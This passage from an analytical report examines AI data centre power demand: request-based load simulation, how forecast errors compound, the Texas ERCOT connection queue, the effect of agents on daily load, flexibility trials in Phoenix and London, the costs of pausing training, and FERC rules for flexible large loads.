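The 1 kW covers the rest of each server. The overhead covers cooling and power conversion, and the researchers set it at 1.3 in their example.

They tested the method on recordings held out of training. For five dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the energy error averaged between 0.6% and 4.5%. The error was about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Their power use depends partly on which parts are used, and the request schedule doesn't include that information. Many of the largest recent models have this design, so the higher error may be more relevant.

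Even an 11% error is small compared with the error from assuming that every server always draws its rated power. In tests with one Llama model, that assumption overstated energy use by 244%. Assuming a constant average power draw gave an error of 17%, and the new method gave an error of 6%.

Wilkins and colleagues then simulated a data hall with 240 servers, using a day of coding requests that Azure received in May 2024:

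| | Every server at rated power | Simulated from requests |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1.19 MW | 0.75 MW |
| Average | 1.19 MW | 0.63 MW |
| Load factor | 100% | 84% |
| Largest change in 15 minutes | none | 0.11 MW |

A company that sized its grid connection from the ratings would request nearly 60% more capacity than the simulated peak. If the same proportions held for a site that peaked at 100 MW, the company would request about 159 MW. The site's largest change in load over 15 minutes would be about 15 MW, an average of only 1 MW a minute.

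Adding up the servers' power use removed most of the short swings. Variability fell from 58% of average power for one server to 13% for the site. If the 240 servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 4%, so most of the remaining variability probably came from their shared daily cycle.

The simulated load is probably smoother than the load at some real sites. The researchers gave each server the same Azure log with a random shift in time, which prevented bursts from coinciding. They also kept the overhead constant, although cooling takes more power on hot days, when the grid is most likely to be short. They had no meter readings from the real site behind the log, so the tests on single servers are stronger evidence than the figure of 0.75 MW.

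A company with a 159 MW connection and a 100 MW peak could also add servers until it used the whole connection. In another part of the study, equipment ratings would have allowed 23 racks on a 600 kW supply, but the simulated load left room for 57. A utility can count on the 100 MW peak only if the contract limits the site to it.

The method could still give utilities better information than a single number on a form. Companies don't like to disclose their traffic or how they run their models, but they could run the software themselves and hand over only the load profile. Some places already require a projected profile before a data centre can connect. But the profile can only be as accurate as the company's guess about future requests.

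### Why errors multiply over several years

To estimate the serving load in one utility's area, a planner needs four quantities:

average load in watts = daily users × requests per user × watt-hours per request × share served locally ÷ 24

Suppose a planner expects a service to have 100 million daily users in 2031. Each sends 20 requests a day at 1 Wh each, and the company serves 30% of them from the utility's area. The average load would be 25 MW. Small errors in each estimate can change it a great deal:

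| What happens by 2031 | Average local load |
|---|---|
| All four estimates are correct | 25 MW |
| Energy per request is 50% higher | 38 MW |
| All four are 50% higher | 127 MW |
| All four are a third lower | 5 MW |

The extreme cases differ by a factor of about 26, though independent errors would partly cancel. If each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the combined error is typically a factor of 2.25 (1.5 raised to the square root of four). The load would then usually fall between about 11 and 56 MW, still too wide a range for choosing a transformer.

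Energy per request is probably the hardest of the four to estimate, because the kinds of requests users make can change. If each user replaced one of the 20 requests with an agent task at Ritchie's figure of 100 Wh, the average load would rise from 25 MW to about 149 MW with the same number of users and requests.

Such assumptions go out of date quickly. Balanced requests and requests with long prompts together made up 98.5% of an Azure log from 2023, and *AGFT* (2025) reports that the mix had changed drastically a year later. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank within a year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred. Daily requests rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined into early 2026, so a forecast that extended the summer's growth would have predicted a rise instead of a fall.

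The local share is a particular problem for a small utility because a company can serve most text requests from wherever it finds power. A national forecast could be nearly right while one utility gets twice the load it planned for and its neighbour gets none.

Planners need to forecast a training campus differently. Its owner usually announces how much power it will need, and planners can check that figure against the number of chips. But if the owner says a 1 GW campus will open in 2028 and it opens in 2030, the forecast is 1 GW too high for two years.

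Large campuses also fill up in stages. The largest new load in Texas in early 2026 came from a single campus, according to FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026), but that load was only a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the site. An owner may also switch a campus from training to serving once a model is finished. The connection would stay the same size, but the utility would then have to forecast a serving load.

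This contrast is less sharp in practice, because companies also request connections of a stated size for serving sites. A utility can therefore decide how large a substation a site needs without counting chatbot users. As with a training campus, it has to judge whether the company will build the site and how much of the connection it will use.

### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a list of large customers that want to connect. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the total at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that it had passed 474 GW by August 2026, across more than 1,800 projects, 90% of them data centres. That is more than five times the state's record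 hourly demand of 91.1 GW, set on 22 July according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026).

A request to join the queue is weak evidence that a project is real. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that a company only had to fill out an information form to join, and that speculators did so without securing money or tenants. The total load in ERCOT's queue can also jump when one utility submits its requests, as it did when Oncor's submissions pushed the total past 410 GW, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026).

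Very little of the queue was using power. In its report for April, ERCOT (2026) counted 321 GW of requests for which it had received no engineering studies. Large customers already in operation accounted for 5.9 GW, and another 3.2 GW had approval to start but were not running. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the 5.9 GW is the sum of the highest load each site has ever reached. It overstates the sites' combined demand because they did not all peak at the same time.

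Planners then had to turn this list into a forecast. In January 2026, the latest forecast showed peak demand rising to 145 GW by 2031, according to Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026*. Three months later, ERCOT used data from the state's utilities to produce a preliminary forecast of 278 GW for 2029 and 368 GW for 2032. More than 250 GW of that came from large customers. ERCOT said the forecast was wrong, and ERCOT (2026) later acknowledged that few people in the industry found it credible for planning.

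ERCOT proposed two ways to correct it. One would compare the computing sites that companies had expected to start by 1 March 2026 with those that did, and cut future requests in proportion. The other would count only projects in "Batch Zero," the first group that ERCOT would study together, which need more evidence that they are real. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, chose the Batch Zero method in June.

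Percentage cuts had already caused trouble in 2025, when a commissioner named Hjaltman questioned figures of 48% and 55% in ERCOT's adjusted forecasts and asked ERCOT to show its calculations, according to S&P Global. A single percentage is also a poor tool for planning a particular power line, because a project usually gets built or it doesn't. If half of ten proposed 1 GW sites go ahead, the state gets 5 GW of new load, but each site needs either a full 1 GW connection or none.

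Even Batch Zero contained 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, more than twice the record peak. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects before ERCOT could approve any more connections. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December and that officials warned the pause could affect the next long-term forecast.

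If companies built between 10% and 40% of Batch Zero, Texas would have to connect sites with a rated demand of 20 to 80 GW, a fourfold range. Peak demand would vary by a factor of only 1.6 depending on whether those sites reached their full rating or 63% of it, as in the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues. The 80 GW figure is doubtful because Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, but planners still can't tell which projects will drop out.

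The Texas record therefore suggests that uncertainty about what gets built can outweigh uncertainty about how the computers are used. ERCOT's forecast more than doubled within months, far faster than AI use could have changed, although new state rules on which connection requests to count may explain part of the jump. The evidence is weaker for places where joining the queue costs more. Construction also depends on use, because companies decide what to build partly by guessing how many people will pay for AI. If they guess wrong, some data centres will be left unbuilt or half empty.

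### Agents and the daily pattern

Agents could change the daily pattern of serving load as well as its size, because an agent can keep calling a model until it finishes a task, even at night when most people have stopped sending requests.

Nixon and colleagues found signs that software already sends much of the traffic on their platform. About half of consecutive requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of each other, too fast for someone typing. The usual gap between a user's requests also shortened in early 2026, and it was shortest for a model that people mainly use for coding and agents. They suggest that growing use of agents may partly explain this. Still, automated traffic had not flattened the daily and weekly cycle.

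The effect on the grid depends on when agents work. Suppose chat on a service varies evenly between 40 MW at night and 100 MW by day, and agents add an average of 50 MW:

| When agents work | Lowest load | Peak load | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly around the clock | 90 MW | 150 MW | 80% |
| On the same daily cycle as chat | 69 MW | 171 MW | 70% |
| On the opposite cycle, mostly at night | 111 MW | 129 MW | 93% |

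All three use the same energy over a day, but their peaks differ by 42 MW. Agents that people start and supervise at work would probably run during office hours and raise the existing peak. Agents that a company runs overnight would instead add load when demand is low. Some long tasks may start in the afternoon and continue into the evening peak in household demand.

Agents could also make the load less smooth from minute to minute. Wilkins and colleagues expect agents' chains of requests to make bursts coincide more often across servers. Scheduled jobs could have a similar effect. If thousands of unrelated companies tell their agents to start at midnight or on the hour, their requests will arrive together.

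Nixon and colleagues recorded a burst of activity on one popular model when many previously quiet users became active at about the same time. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated software may have caused it. Planners could easily forecast a burst that recurs at midnight once it had happened a few times, but they would have no earlier load data for one that begins when a software company switches on a new agent for all its customers.

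## Whether serving load can be cut or moved when supply is short

When demand exceeds the forecast on a hot evening, the grid operator needs somebody to use less power. A company can help by slowing, moving or delaying some inference. In trials at working data centres, most of the power saved came from training and batch jobs, which partly supports the common assumption that training can be cut and inference can't. But the owner of a large training run may refuse to pause it.

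### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, in which software called Conductor controlled a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Ten of the fifteen authors work for Emerald AI, which makes Conductor, and the others work for NVIDIA, a local utility and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. *Nature Energy* published the work in 2026 as *AI data centres as grid-interactive assets*.

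The researchers sorted jobs into four classes by how much speed each could lose over three to six hours. Flex 0 jobs could lose none, Flex 1 up to 10%, Flex 2 up to 25% and Flex 3 up to 50%. Conductor could limit each chip's power, pause a job or give it fewer chips.

On 1 and 3 May, during the local utilities' peak hours, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% from its average and hold the cut for three hours. It had 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Afterwards, power had to stay below its earlier level so that postponed work did not create a new peak. Conductor met both targets, and no job lost more speed than its class allowed.

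None of the reduction came from live serving, because Colangelo and colleagues put real-time inference in Flex 0 and did not cut its power. Some of the reduction did come from batch inference. In one of the four workload mixes they tested, half the servers ran inference jobs in Flex 1, 2 or 3.

Protecting some jobs means cutting the others harder:

cut needed from flexible jobs = cut for the whole cluster ÷ flexible jobs' share of its power

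In another mix, 14 of the 32 servers ran inference that Conductor could not cut back. If every server drew the same power, the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the cluster's power by 25%. At a site where live requests took 80% of the power, stopping everything else would reduce the total by at most 20%.

The trial is weaker evidence about frontier training. The 256 chips could draw only about 100 kW, and the largest training job used 64 of them. If a single run fills a whole campus, there are no lower-priority jobs to pause, so its owner would have to slow or stop the run itself. When the researchers set moderate power limits, training a model from scratch also slowed more than fine-tuning or inference did.

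### Britain and Oregon

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that tested faster and longer cuts. The trial used 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips, drawing 130 kW, at a site run by the cloud company Nebius. Over five days in December 2025, EPRI and the grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests, some without warning, which together set more than 200 power targets.

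The cluster met all of them. It cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in a replay of a 2019 lightning strike, and by 40% within about a minute in other tests. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. Conductor didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish, which makes the test more realistic. But the jobs were again training, fine-tuning and batch inference, so the trial did not test live requests.

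National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* suggests that the method could let British data centres return more than 2 GW to the grid when needed, out of over 6 GW expected by 2030. That estimate assumes that sites with tens of thousands of times the total load would behave like one 130 kW cluster with no users waiting. National Grid lists Emerald AI in its investment arm's portfolio, so it also has a financial interest.

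*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's data centres in Oregon, Nebraska, the south-eastern United States, Europe and Taiwan have reduced non-urgent computing during ordinary operations when the grid was under stress. It doesn't say how large the cuts were. The reductions suggest that delaying work is practical outside a trial, though the evidence again covers only work that could wait.

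### Four ways to reduce a serving load

Williams and colleagues tested moving requests between two clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, Illinois. Each had 80 H100 chips and drew 60 kW. During a winter demand peak for the utility Dominion, they limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 W, a little over half its maximum, for three hours. Software that sends each request to the faster cluster then moved about 10% of the traffic to Chicago.

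Users in this test would barely have noticed. In Ashburn the average wait for the first token rose by about 30 milliseconds. In Chicago it jumped briefly, until the cluster brought more chips into service. A benchmarking program generated the traffic, although the paper's introduction calls it live. The result therefore shows that the routing works, but not how real customers would react.

Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW because the moved requests still needed electricity. Moving load therefore helps only if the other grid has power to spare. Both cities are in PJM's area, so this move could relieve a crowded network in Virginia but would do much less in a region-wide shortage. *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid*, an essay in the electricity economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, describes a better case in which PJM is near its limits on a hot August afternoon while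 cooler weather leaves the neighbouring Midwest grid with spare capacity.

The receiving site also needs spare chips. To move all the requests from a 100 MW site, a company would need roughly 100 MW of computing elsewhere, either idle or doing less urgent work. Keeping that much equipment idle so it could be used a few hours a year would be very expensive, but a company that trains models at the other site could pause some of that training to make room.

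**Slowing the chips.** A power limit saves electricity only if the chip would otherwise exceed it. An H100 on a lightly used text service already draws less than 300 W, so a 375 W limit would save nothing. Chips generating video draw 590–692 W, so the same limit would cut their power by 36–46%, but users would wait longer for their clips. The Ashburn test cannot show how much delay slowing the chips would cause on its own, because some requests moved to Chicago at the same time.

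**Using smaller models.** During a shortage, a company can send some questions to a smaller model or turn off lengthy reasoning. The IEA's figures for ordinary text were 0.31 Wh of chip energy for a large model and 0.05 Wh for a medium-sized one. If all requests normally went to the large model, moving 30% of them to the medium-sized one would cut chip energy by about 25%. The real saving would probably be lower, because idle chips still draw power and the smaller model needs chips of its own.

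This method would give some users worse answers, though many simple questions would be answered equally well. A business that pays for a particular model may not accept a substitute. The Emerald trials did not test this method.

**Delaying requests that can wait.** According to Bashir and colleagues, a company can postpone transcribing video, summarising documents and computing embeddings (lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts) with little effect on users. But the work still has to run later. A site that postpones 20 MW of it for three hours has 60 MWh to catch up on, which takes six hours if it has 10 MW to spare.

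Companies don't always control the work they would need to delay or move. The Knowledge Problem essay contrasts OpenAI, which can reschedule its own training, with Amazon's cloud business, which can't simply pause a customer's job to help PJM. For a cloud company, a customer's training run may be as hard to interrupt as a chatbot. It can mostly just shift its own internal work, use batteries and generators, or sign contracts in which customers agree to be flexible.

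### How much flexibility a grid would need

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could take 76 GW of new load, about 10% of the country's peak demand, if that load used less power when the grid was most strained. This assumes the new customers would give up 0.25% of the energy they could use in a year. The estimate rises to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of US peak load. It added the same amount of new load to every hour. When the total exceeded the highest summer or winter demand that the area had already met, the study counted the excess as energy the new customers would have to do without. It then adjusted the added load until these cuts averaged 0.25% of the new customers' maximum annual use.

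For a new 1 GW site, the annual cut would be

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.25% ≈ 22 GWh

This is the same amount of energy as 22 hours of complete shutdown, but it would be spread over about 85 hours a year, in events lasting 1.7 hours on average. The average cut in those hours would be about 26%, close to the Phoenix target. The average hides a wide range:

| Cut needed from the new load | Hours a year |
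|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 24 |
| 10–25% | 26 |
| 25–50% | 23 |
| More than 50% | 12 |

If all the new sites shared the cuts equally, cuts as deep as the Phoenix cluster's would be enough in 50 of the 85 hours. A 40% cut, as in London, would be enough in some of another 23. In the remaining 12 hours, sites would have to cut more deeply than either trial attempted.

But they might not have to stop computing. Norris and colleagues count a site as flexible if it switches to its own generators or moves work to another facility, since either reduces the power it takes from the grid. A serving site with enough backup power could therefore meet the same terms as a training site that pauses.

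The estimate has serious limits, most of which Norris and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes power can flow freely within each grid area, so a site could stay within the region's total and still overload a local line. It also leaves out how long power plants take to start and how fast they can change their output. It may understate the room in some areas because it excludes the reserve capacity that utilities hold above past peaks. The researchers call it a first-order assessment and warn that it doesn't mean the country can avoid building power plants and lines.

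Critics doubt that data centres would deliver the cuts. Bashir and colleagues call the analysis optimistic because companies training models have no incentive to offer the flexibility it assumes. A reader's comment on the Knowledge Problem essay cites Margarita Patria, who reports that utilities think they can't rely on such flexibility when planning for enough supply. Their worry is reasonable, because a customer that fails to cut its load during a shortage doesn't help the grid when it needs relief.

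According to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, another study found that the United States would need up to 15% less new gas capacity, or roughly 12 GW, if data centres left the grid entirely during the costliest 1% or 2% of peak hours. Like the Duke estimate, this is the potential benefit if companies provided that flexibility.

### What it costs to pause training

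Bashir and colleagues argue that delaying a model costs a company more than grids pay for flexibility. They say demand-response programmes, which pay customers to use less power when asked, typically offer $30 to $50 a year per kilowatt, while the model's future revenue may be in the billions. They describe the payment as a few thousand dollars, but that is much too low for a large site. At those rates, a 1 GW campus would receive $30–50 million a year.

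The rental price of the chips gives a rough minimum for the cost of a pause. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and each H100 accounts for about 0.91 kW of a training server's average power. At $2 an hour, the computing lost is worth

$2 ÷ 0.91 kW ≈ $2.20 per kilowatt-hour

A payment of $30–50 would then cover 14 to 23 hours of full shutdown a year. The cuts in the Duke estimate add up to 22 hours, or about $48 of lost computing per kilowatt ($36–72 across the range of rental prices). So the usual payments come close to covering the lost computing. Bashir and colleagues put the cost at about 100 times the payment, and almost all of that difference must come from the value of releasing a model sooner.

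Brief cuts in load might not delay a release by much. Spread evenly over the year, 22 lost hours would add about six hours to a 100-day run. Even if every cut fell during the run, the delay would be less than a day, not counting restart time. If the finished model would earn $10 billion in its first year at a steady rate, a 22-hour delay would postpone about $25 million of revenue. A 100 MW site would receive less than that for its flexibility, only $3–5 million, but a 1 GW site would receive more.

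A company might still refuse to cut its load for reasons these figures leave out. It may worry that a rival will release first, that a restart will go wrong, or that the cuts will last longer than the grid operator promises. Norris and colleagues report that few data centres have joined demand-response programmes, because the payments are modest and their operators fear breaking promises to customers. Nowicka also finds that AI companies would rather install generators and batteries than interrupt their work.

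Cryptocurrency mining shows how much an operator's willingness to cut load depends on the value of the computing. One company in Texas earned more in a month from demand response than from mining bitcoin, and at times cut its load by 95%, according to Norris and colleagues. Its machines were probably no easier to pause than a training cluster with a recent checkpoint, but the work it gave up was worth much less.

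High electricity prices could sometimes make pausing worthwhile. Bashir and colleagues say that spot prices, which buyers pay for power at short notice, are capped near $5,000 a megawatt-hour, or $5 a kilowatt-hour. That is more than twice the rental value of the computing a kilowatt-hour can power. A company paying that price would save money by pausing, unless it valued speed much more highly than the chip rental price implies. A company with a fixed-price contract would not have this reason to pause.

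### Rules that reward flexibility

A faster connection is a much larger reward than a demand-response payment. The Knowledge Problem essay cites an analysis by the companies Camus and encoord and a Princeton University research group. It found that a 500 MW data centre could reach full operation three to five years sooner if it accepted cuts to its grid power under certain conditions and brought its own generating capacity. Starting three years sooner adds about 26,000 hours of operation, while the cuts in the Duke estimate are equivalent to 22 hours of shutdown a year.

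US regulators have been trying to turn that bargain into rules for non-firm service, in which the customer gives up guaranteed supply. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting large loads. According to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*, the proposal included a 60-day study for large customers that agreed to be curtailable or to run their own generation nearby.

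FERC then made more limited changes. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer non-firm service to customers that share a site with a power plant until the necessary upgrades were complete. It also proposed a permanent non-firm option for them. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the agency approved faster studies for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. FERC has since approved non-firm service for large loads there too, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

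The broadest step came in June 2026, when FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. The subjects it listed included transmission services designed for flexible large loads (FERC, 2026). The law firm White & Case says the orders also call for non-firm service while upgrades are under way.

Deciding which customers must cut their use when supply is short has proved difficult. On 9 October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November five grid operators submitted proposals that Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, describes as sweeping. PJM proposed to study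 new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexibility or on customers that bring their own capacity (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Developers therefore still face different terms in different regions. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules at the end of November as more fractured than ever. In June, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data centre companies also lacked common operating guidelines for flexible sites.

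Silicon Valley Power, which supplies Santa Clara, California, already offers larger connections to data centres whose flexibility Emerald AI manages, according to an account from the company published by the World Economic Forum (2026). Emerald AI, NVIDIA and the data centre company Digital Realty also planned to open a 96 MW flexible site in Virginia later in 2026. The site would be more than 700 times the size of the London cluster and a far better test of whether a commercial site can deliver the promised flexibility, particularly if it serves live users.
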